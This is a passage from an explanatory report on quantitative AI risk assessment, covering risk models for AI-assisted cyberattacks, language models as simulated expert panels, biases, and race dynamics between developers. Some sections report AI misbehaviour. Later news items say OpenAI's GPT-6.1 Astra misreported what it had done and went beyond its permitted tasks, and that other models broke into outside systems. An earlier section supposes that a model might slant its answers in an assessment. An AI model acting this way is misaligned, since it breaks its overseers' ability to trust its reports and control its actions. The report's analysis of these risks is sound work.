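Under the formula, a control rating of 5 reduces the risk to zero, however dangerous the system is, and even the lowest rating, 1, removes a fifth of it. Multiplying the ratings is also questionable because, as Krisper explains, the numbers only show the order of the levels. If each level represents a tenfold increase, a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has ten times the expected loss of a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 3, but it scores 5 while the smaller risk scores 6. This error is most likely to affect rare catastrophes.

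### Breaking a harm into steps

A risk model avoids this arithmetic by using probabilities throughout. In the hospital example, an attacker might have to get into a software supplier's network, move from there into the hospital's, and disrupt patient care before anyone intervenes. The company estimates the chance of each step and multiplies the estimates together.

Decomposition, or splitting the question into parts, lets the company put each part to someone who knows about it. A hospital's security staff can estimate how quickly they would notice an intruder, even if they know nothing about language models. The risk model also shows which step reduces the risk most. Some errors also cancel out. If three estimates are each wrong by a factor of two and the directions of their errors are independent, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3, compared with a factor of eight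 if all three are too high.

Decomposition can also make a harm look less likely than it is. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, but ten steps at 95% give 60%. An assessor who hesitates to write anything as high as 95% can make almost any harm seem improbable by dividing it into enough steps. A chain of steps also describes only one route, and an attacker who fails at one step may find a way around it.

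### When one cause affects every step

The most serious mistake is often to treat the steps as independent. Suppose each of the three steps in the hospital attack succeeds 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI model has a hidden capability that helps with all three steps. Each step succeeds 80% of the time if the model has this capability and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

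| Hidden capability | Probability | Each step succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20% | 80% | 51.2% |
| Absent | 80% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 10.2% |

The average for each step is still 20% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%), so an expert who estimated each step separately would give the same three answers as before. But the attack now succeeds about 10% of the time, nearly 13 times as often as it would if the steps were independent.

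The company can avoid the error by asking about each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Success at the first step raises the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 80%. The chance of success is then 65% at the second step and, after two successes, 79% at the third. Multiplying 20%, 65% and 79% gives the correct 10%. An expert who answers "20%" to all three questions has probably not taken the earlier successes into account.

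Dependence between steps lowers the overall probability of a harm when the steps are alternative routes to it, as with the ten routes to loss of control. If any one of the three steps were enough, treating them as independent would give 49%, and accounting for the hidden capability would reduce this to 31%.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that the quantities they include are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. Modelling these connections is laborious, because five quantities can be connected in 10 pairs and ten quantities in 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the factors that lead to it, can represent a shared cause, such as a hidden capability behind both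 skills. But an event that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts may have little basis for estimating most of them. Adding one or two important shared causes is more realistic than modelling every connection.

### A published model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Jackson and colleagues summarise a quantitative model of AI misuse that Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues published in two papers in 2025. Murray was also an organiser of the workshop paper, so the summary is not independent. The model estimates how much extra damage cyberattacks would cause each year if attackers had help from language models.

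The researchers first chose representative scenarios, classified by the type of attacker, the target and the method. They used historical data to estimate the damage without AI. Experts then looked at how well language models performed on two standard tests of hacking skill, and estimated how a model with a given score would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a successful attack. The researchers put these questions to both human experts and language models acting as experts.

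The researchers fitted a curve to the experts' estimates of each probability to represent the uncertainty. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from every curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This gave a range of annual damage instead of a single figure. They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them work faster or allowed less skilled people to take part.

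This procedure makes the step from test scores to harm explicit, so other people can dispute it. It also shows how much the result depends on the experts' estimates. If AI increases each of the four quantities by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold (1.5⁴), but if it increases each by only a quarter, the damage rises 2.4-fold. Tests of hacking skill alone cannot establish which estimate is closer to the truth. The simulated range may also be too narrow if the computer draws each value independently, because an expert panel that underestimates one quantity will probably underestimate the others.

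### What a total can and cannot support

Any such model covers only the scenarios that someone chose to include. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds. If a company's limit is 5% and its modelled scenarios add up to 7%, the risk exceeds the limit regardless of what was left out, but a total of 3% would not show that the risk is below the limit. This assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios are sound, because exaggerated ones could outweigh the omissions.

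Adding detail to a risk model does not reliably improve it. Participants doubted that complex models are worthwhile when the data are so poor, since more detail can give a false impression of accuracy and make the result depend heavily on weak assumptions. A figure such as 2.37% implies that the assessors could tell it from 2.36%, when they may not be sure whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. Detailed models also go out of date as attackers and defenders change their methods. Participants generally preferred to update a model when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates.

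There are no past AI catastrophes to test a whole risk model against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of it. For example, an experiment that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers with one task could test the model's estimate for that step. Companies can also build several models on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk, but if the same safeguard reduces it most in both, a company has enough information to choose that safeguard.

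Another check is to change each input and see how far the total moves. In the hidden-capability example, doubling the per-step success rate without the capability, from 5% to 10%, leaves the total at about 10%. Halving the probability that the capability exists, from 20% to 10%, cuts the total to about 5%. The company would therefore gain little from estimating more carefully how ordinary attackers perform, and would learn far more from testing whether the model has the capability. A conclusive result would change the estimated chance of a successful attack from 10% to either 51% or about 0.01%.

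## Using AI systems as assessors and assistants

A detailed risk model needs dozens of estimates, and few people are qualified to give them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and the relevant harm. They and other researchers have therefore tried using language models in place of the experts. Companies also use language models as assistants that suggest answers for an employee to accept or change.

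### How a simulated panel works

Murray and colleagues begin with a task from a standard test of hacking skill. They prompt a language model to describe the skills the task requires, and how an AI system that could solve it might help a real attacker. In a second prompt, they include this description and ask for a probability. They tell the model to set the lowest and highest plausible values, check for over- or underconfidence, and compare the answer with real-world experience. They repeat this with five expert profiles and take the mean of the probabilities. One profile is a "red team operator", someone companies pay to test their systems by attacking them.

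In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) add the exchange of reasons typical of a Delphi study. A language model simulates five experts, who each give an estimate, a range and a written rationale. The model also acts as the organiser and summarises the answers between rounds. The researchers combine the final answers, usually with a mean or median.

A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, while a company can rerun a simulated one whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added more recent observations, the median estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell by 11% to 28%.

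### Comparisons with test results and human experts

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated panel on questions with known answers. They gave it the scores of various AI systems on a hacking test and asked it to estimate the score of a system they had left out. Across three tests, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. However, filling a gap in a table of similar results is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack on a hospital.

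Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study by Murray and colleagues, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malicious software with the help of AI systems of varying ability. The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

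GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to the first human panel than the second panel was. But it must also have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 − 5.0), and nobody knows which panel was right. Opus 4.1 tended to give higher estimates than the first panel, while the second panel tended to give lower ones, so Opus 4.1 and the second panel were probably almost 30 points apart.

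Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found closer agreement on a model of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Because errors multiply along a chain of steps, five estimates that are each 6% too low in relative terms would make the total 27% too low. Barrett and colleagues suspect that their simulated experts underestimate the total risk, because the simulated experts in previous experiments resembled the more conservative human experts. In the malware study, however, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than both human panels, so a company cannot apply one standard correction to every simulated panel.

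Agreement was worse for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and for some long-range forecasts. There was also a large gap in estimates of the money a ransomware attack would bring in, which Lorenz and Fritz traced to the question's wording. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was meant to be about the payment alone. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They could spot the problem because they had human answers for comparison, which a company using only a simulated panel would lack.

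### Five profiles on one model

Averaging several answers helps only if their errors differ. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on the same model initially gave estimates 2.4 points apart, while the same profile on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts saw the summary, the gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five profiles on one model are therefore not much better than one expert answering five times, and their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

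Barrett and colleagues also found less variation among simulated experts than among human ones. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow. In their tests on questions with known answers, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

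Using models from several developers is therefore better than adding profiles. But those models were probably trained on much of the same text, so a false claim that appears on thousands of websites could affect them all.

### Using a model to judge models

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had mixed views on simulated experts. Some worried that the method is new and lacks evidence, but there was also a strong desire to test it because so few people know both AI and the relevant field. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities, and agreement with human experts is a poor substitute when human panels disagree with each other.

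Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed. A language model learns mostly from text written before the newest systems existed. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so without an up-to-date briefing it could easily underestimate what a 2026 model can do. More troublingly, a capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. The comparisons above did not test for this. A company can reduce the danger by using another developer's model, but that model might have the same tendency.

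Officials may also trust human experts more, even where a model forecasts equally well. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight. One sensible way to do this is to run simulated panels on every estimate in a risk model, then give human experts the estimates where the models differ or that most affect the total.

### Language models in the classic experiments

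In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show the same biases as people. They gave 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. From each company they chose an older model and two more advanced ones, one large and one small. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither.

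Six of the questions were about preferences. In the first question of one pair, someone who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, someone who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

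The other ten questions were about beliefs and had correct answers. They tested for errors such as overconfidence and reading too much into recent data. The results for two of the companies show the overall pattern.

| Models | Older | Advanced, small | Advanced, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude: human-like answers to 6 preference questions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google's Gemini: rational answers to 10 belief questions | 2 | 5 | 10 |

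The larger and more advanced models made choices more like people's, but made fewer errors about probabilities. Bini and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked models to forecast a random series of numbers. The smaller models, like people, expected each movement to last longer than it would, while the larger ones forecast more accurately. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power improve its beliefs, but they did not test either explanation.

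Only one of the corrections tested worked. Telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) made its answers somewhat more rational. Versions that added useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

In a risk assessment, estimating the chance of an attack on a hospital is a question about beliefs, while deciding whether to accept that chance is partly a question about preferences. The study is therefore a reason to be especially wary of letting a model decide which risks to accept, and much weaker support for trusting its probability estimates. The belief questions have known answers and come from well-known research, so they may have been in the models' training data. Answering them correctly does not show that a model can estimate the probability of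 something unprecedented. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) cites dozens of studies that found biases in language models, including anchoring and framing effects, although newer models no longer show some of them. It also cites evidence that models respond more strongly than people to defaults and question order. A company should therefore test the wording of its questions as carefully on a simulated panel as on a human one. This is easier with a simulated panel because the company can run both versions hundreds of times without earlier answers affecting later ones.

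### When an assistant fills in the form

When a language model only suggests an answer, the main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an assistant might draft "yes" when asked whether the company has tested its model's ability to attack hospital networks. An employee might then approve the answer despite remembering that the test covered only one type of network.

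Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Amplifier Effect* that compliance software can multiply such mistakes. Many companies have to answer similar questions under several laws and standards, so some software links the questions and copies an answer from one to the others. An AI assistant can suggest new links. If a company works with four frameworks and each question has about three matches in each of the other three, a single answer supports about ten claims (1 + 3 × 3).

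In a worked example, an employee says that the company's risk assessment covers known security flaws and attaches a scan as evidence. The software copies the answer and the scan to three other questions. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four claims rest on inadequate evidence, although the employee made only one decision.

The example also has a problem that better evidence would not solve. The last question in the chain is whether the company's products go on sale without known exploitable flaws. A company could truthfully say that its assessment covers known flaws while knowing that its product has one. Each question resembles the next, but the first and last are about different things, so copying a correct answer along the chain can produce a false claim.

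Kekatos and colleagues present an argument about software design and did not measure how people use it. They scored 13 products on features such as whether each copied answer needs separate approval. They inspected the code of two EU-funded platforms, which they call their own, and relied on public product pages and a market analysis for the other 11 products. Their own platforms scored lowest. They propose a way to measure the effect in real use but have not yet reported results.

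The software examined deals mainly with cybersecurity and data protection, but a frontier developer could make the same mistake if it confirmed that it had assessed every catastrophic risk in California's law, then copied that answer into its EU documents. The answer could be wrong there because the EU's Code also requires an assessment of harmful manipulation.

### How people respond to suggestions

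Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 student and professional developers think aloud while each worked for an hour on their own or open-source projects. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and judged that 48.8% of all actions showed a cognitive bias.

The paper also gives a figure of 56.4%, but describes it in two ways. The introduction describes it as the share of language-model actions that were biased, which implies that about 44% of other actions were also biased. The abstract describes it as the share of biased actions that involved a language model, which implies that about 69% of language-model actions and 36% of other actions were biased. Bias was more common when developers used a model under either description.

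This does not show that the models caused the difference, because developers chose when to use them and may have used them for harder work. The researchers also had to decide which actions were biased, usually without a correct answer to compare them with. The study is a good reason to investigate the same problem among risk assessors, but its percentages may not apply to them.

The Behavioural Insights Team ran a randomised experiment in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants faced four decisions designed to produce well-known biases. One group had no AI assistant, a second could choose to consult one, and a third had to consult one before answering. A fourth group had to consult a version that encouraged reflection without giving the answer.

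In one scenario, participants drove a passenger to the airport by the more reliable of two routes. Some learned that the passenger had missed the flight, and others that the journey had gone well. A bad result increased the share who would choose the less reliable route next time by 32 percentage points among participants without an assistant, and by 10 points among those who had to consult one. The assistant also reduced the effect of money already spent on a hotel room from 29 points to 16.

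Anchoring almost disappeared when participants estimated the number of births per day in the US, because the assistant could tell them the answer. It remained nearly as strong with the version of the assistant that only encouraged reflection. Much of the benefit in this scenario therefore came from looking up a fact, which an assessor can't do for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The assistant sometimes gave poor advice. In a choice between magazine subscriptions, it correctly warned that an inferior option was there to make a more expensive one look attractive, but then recommended the more expensive one. People who had to consult it were also less likely to choose the cheap subscription. The results are somewhat uncertain because 94% of the group without an assistant finished the experiment, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the standard assistant. The people who stayed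 may have been more patient or more willing to take advice.

An AI system can also influence its users' judgement after they stop using it. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research in which clinicians who had worked with a biased AI model continued to make biased diagnoses without it. An assessor who has used an AI assistant may therefore not be an independent check on it, even if they no longer use it.

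### Checks an assessor can apply

The simplest check is to have people record their own estimate and reasons before they see the machine's. They can then revise the estimate, but the file should include both versions and the reason for any change. If an assessor moves from 10% to 3% after seeing the machine's 2%, a reviewer can ask what new information justified the change. Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on incorrect AI suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the suggestion.

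A company can measure automation bias by planting errors. It might put 20 wrong suggestions that the attached documents contradict into a practice assessment. If staff approve eight of them, they are missing 40% of such errors, and the company should not count their approval as an independent review. When software copies an answer to another question, someone should read that question and check that the evidence covers it before approving the copy.

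Simulated panels need a different safeguard because they are easy to rerun. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any one run will put the risk below the company's limit. If the company does five independent runs, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one will give the result it wants. The company should therefore choose the models, prompts and number of runs in advance, and report every result.

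Assessors can also check estimates for contradictions, which reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. An attacker should normally be at least as likely to succeed with a more capable AI system as with a less capable one. Barrett and colleagues found that their simulated experts' estimates sometimes broke this rule, while the human experts' did not. If a simulated panel gives a lower risk for the more capable system, the company should find out why before using any of that panel's estimates.

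## Incentives, competition and limits set in advance

After a model's risks have been estimated, someone has to decide whether to release it, and the developer usually earns more if it is released. Standard economics predicts that a company will accept risks when the harm would fall mainly on other people. Behavioural economics adds that it may accept risks that are bad even for the company, because the people in charge underestimate the danger, hate falling behind a rival, or give too much weight to the near future. Making a company pay for the harm will change its behaviour if it knows the risk and ignores it, but a company that has misjudged the risk needs a better estimate or someone who can overrule it.

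### Optimism, losses and the near future

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes between people who underestimate danger because they are myopic, and think an accident is rarer than it is, and those who are optimistic, and know how often it happens but believe that their own risk is below average. The leaders of AI companies don't sound myopic. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Someone could sincerely believe this about AI in general and still be too confident about their own company, so we can't tell from a public estimate of the overall risk whether a leader is optimistic in Trout's sense.

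Trout suspects that he and his peers are unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks, because research has found this to be true of technology startup founders. Venture capital encourages these traits by rewarding very fast growth. Competition adds to the problem because the company that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If five developers each have a 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will release it.

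The dislike of falling behind comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses count for more. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value function in 1992 from the choices of 25 graduate students:

- a gain of x has a value of x^0.88
- a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88

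A gain of 100 is therefore worth 57.5, while a loss of 100 is worth −129.5. Because of the exponent, a loss of 200 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 100, which can make a gamble attractive to someone who is already losing. Suppose a developer has fallen behind and will certainly lose 100 if it finishes its safety tests. If it skips them, it has an even chance of catching up and losing nothing, or of releasing a flawed product and losing 200. The average loss is 100 either way, but the gamble has a value of −119 and the certain loss −129.5, so the developer skips the tests. (This leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.) For gains, the same exponent makes a certain amount more attractive than a gamble with the same average, which fits most people's choice of a certain $500 in the questions Bini and colleagues used.

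Prospect theory's prediction depends on the reference point. Managers who compare their position with a rival's may gamble to catch up. If they instead compare the future with a world in which no disaster has happened, the disaster is the loss, and the theory predicts extra caution. Rivalry does influence what AI companies do. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how OpenAI set a model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, though ordinary competition would also explain that decision.

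Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A common model multiplies all later costs and benefits by the same fraction, say 0.7. Suppose that in January a company plans a March safety test that will cost 8 in lost sales and save 10 the following year. In January both amounts are in the future, so they count as 5.6 and 7, and the test looks worthwhile. In March the cost is immediate and counts as 8, while the benefit still counts as 7, so the company cancels the test even though the actual cost and saving haven't changed.

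Managers can behave this way without being biased. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, as saying that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. A manager who will leave before a rare accident would happen gains little by preventing it.

Nobody appears to have measured optimism, loss aversion or present bias in the people who run AI companies. The evidence on optimism comes from founders and managers in other industries, and the evidence on loss aversion and present bias comes mostly from study volunteers and consumers. The founders of AI startups closely resemble the founders and managers in the optimism research, but executives at an established company such as Google may not.

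### A race between two firms

A modest bias can matter a great deal when companies compete. Experts in the Delphi study ranked such competition among the situations most likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose two firms are racing for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or fast. The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs each firm 300. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, and if both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of winning.

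If both firms are careful, the chance of disaster is 1% and each firm's average payoff is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 300 = 46.5. The last column below shows the payoff a firm would expect if it believed every probability of disaster was half its true size.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster | True average payoff | Payoff the firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1% | 46.5 | 48.25 |
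| Fast | Careful | 10% | 42 | 61 |
| Careful | Fast | 10% | −12 | 4 |
| Fast | Fast | 19% | −16.5 | 16.75 |

If firms judge the risk correctly, each does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful (46.5 against 42) or fast (−12 against −16.5). If both firms estimate the risk at half its true level, going fast looks better in both cases (61 against 48.25, and 16.75 against 4). Both then go fast, each expecting to make 16.75, and each loses 16.5 on average. Even by their own estimates, they would have done better if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. It arises here only because the firms have misjudged the risk, and with these figures an underestimate of about 13% is enough to create it.

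Unbiased firms can also race. If a disaster cost each firm less than 250, perhaps because bankruptcy capped its losses, speed would be the better choice even with correct beliefs. An outsider who sees two companies racing therefore can't tell whether they have misjudged the risk or expect other people to bear it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes disaster more likely, that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that one side's racing encourages the other to race. If so, the true payoffs favour care, as in the example. Much of the disagreement is then about facts that assessors find hardest to estimate, such as how likely a disaster is and how much a winner would keep.

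### What race models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows the team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The teams cut back on safety even though they understand the risk and are not biased.

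They do so partly because of what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At the highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In the two-firm example, this would be like reducing the loss from a disaster to zero, and a firm facing a careful rival would then get 72 from speed and 49.5 from care. More enmity tends to increase the danger, and so does having more teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's skill, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could win the race.

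Teams in that model choose once, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two firms keep developing until each decides to stop. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Roughly, if another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough relative to the gain, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

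Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In the model, two rational firms that trust each other and immediately see when the other stops will both stop before the risk passes a definite limit. If firms learn of a stop slowly, each may keep going because it expects the other to, which makes eventual disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop. Faster news can also backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

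Information increases the danger in the 2016 model, where knowing a rival's skill can tempt a team to take a risk. It usually reduces the danger in the newer model, where knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop. Developers who want to slow down together therefore need a quick way to verify a pause, and they may gain little from revealing how capable their models are. However, both results come from mathematical models, and real companies may not reason this way. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also consider only their own profits, so even a successful agreement could let them continue past the point where the public would want them to stop.

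### A race played for two pounds

Only one experiment seems to have paid people to take part in a simulated AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and told each to represent a company. The rules build on the mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay an extra cost and advance more slowly.

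In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but winners could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

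The 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group chose unsafe development more often, but the researchers added that group later, and the groups differed in other ways: 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

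The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. In one version, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. In the version they had planned in advance, the link was much weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. Players who were behind tended to make more unsafe choices, but mainly when both players had just made safe ones. When a player had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that being behind was linked to fewer unsafe choices.

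The rules also gave trailing players a reason to make unsafe choices that was unrelated to loss aversion. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose could take the extra money from unsafe choices at almost no risk. Other unsafe choices may have been good strategy. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice raises a player's average earnings from 59 units to about 99, because it wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback.

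The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that developers gamble because they see falling behind as a loss. Every player had a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had it. Fernández Domingos and Han cite older experiments on contests in general, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. A better test for AI would make setbacks hurt trailing players too, and compare people racing a rival with people working alone towards the same prize.

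### Promises that are hard to break

People use a commitment device to stop themselves from doing something later, or to penalise themselves if they do it. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested one at a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some customers an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although only 28% of them opened one, after a year savings across the whole group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a comparison group.

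An AI company can do something similar by setting its limit on acceptable risk before it has a finished product to sell. In the example of present bias, the company would commit to the March test in January, while the test still looks worthwhile. But a company can usually rewrite a limit it wrote itself, whereas the customers in the Philippines could not change their minds because the bank held their money. California's law fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and explain why.

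In the two-firm race, a firm that believes the risk is half its true size expects to gain 12.75 more by going fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. A guaranteed penalty of 13 for going fast would therefore make both firms careful, even if neither corrected its beliefs. A promise to be careful, with no penalty for breaking it, would change nothing unless breaking it damaged the firm's reputation or drove away its staff.

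### A dropped pledge and a shelved model

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

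This argument has some merit. In the two-firm example, a firm that stays careful against a fast rival lowers the chance of disaster from 19% to 10%, but the example leaves out anything a careful company might achieve by staying ahead, such as better safety research or influence over regulation. However, every developer that considers itself the careful one can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The change is consistent with present bias, because a promise about the distant future became harder to keep as that future approached. But an unbiased company might have made the same change on learning that its rivals were closer than it had expected. We can't tell from the company's public reasons which explanation is right.

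In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

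OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of the year. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this strength against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

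The decision shows that a developer can hold back an important product while competing with other developers. It is weaker evidence that limits set in advance work, because the reports do not specify what the bar was or whether OpenAI had fixed it before testing. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so it was giving up only an improvement. It was also under scrutiny after other models had broken into outside systems during the summer.

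Customers also have their own reasons to dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Trout argues that competition encourages companies to fix such problems because fixing them improves the product. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, since customers will probably never notice. OpenAI's restraint over GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do about a model that customers liked but that had a 2% chance of helping to cause a disaster.

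The two decisions suggest that a useful limit should state the test, the result that would stop a release, and who decides if the result is ambiguous. A company could also agree that any change to the limit will apply only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then correct a badly chosen limit, but could not loosen one to let a product pass that was about to fail. The decisions do not show which company is more cautious, because Anthropic changed a general rule about development and OpenAI made a choice about one release.

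A limit is harder to abandon if someone outside the company can enforce it. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately, under which the US government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary proved an imminent risk to one particular court. An order to stop training would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin is arguing for a position, and he accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it. The company has since said it will rewrite the part of the bill that restricts state laws. Still, an enforcer who has to wait until a threat is imminent can do little about risks that develop quickly or whose timing nobody can predict.

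### Insurance and its limits

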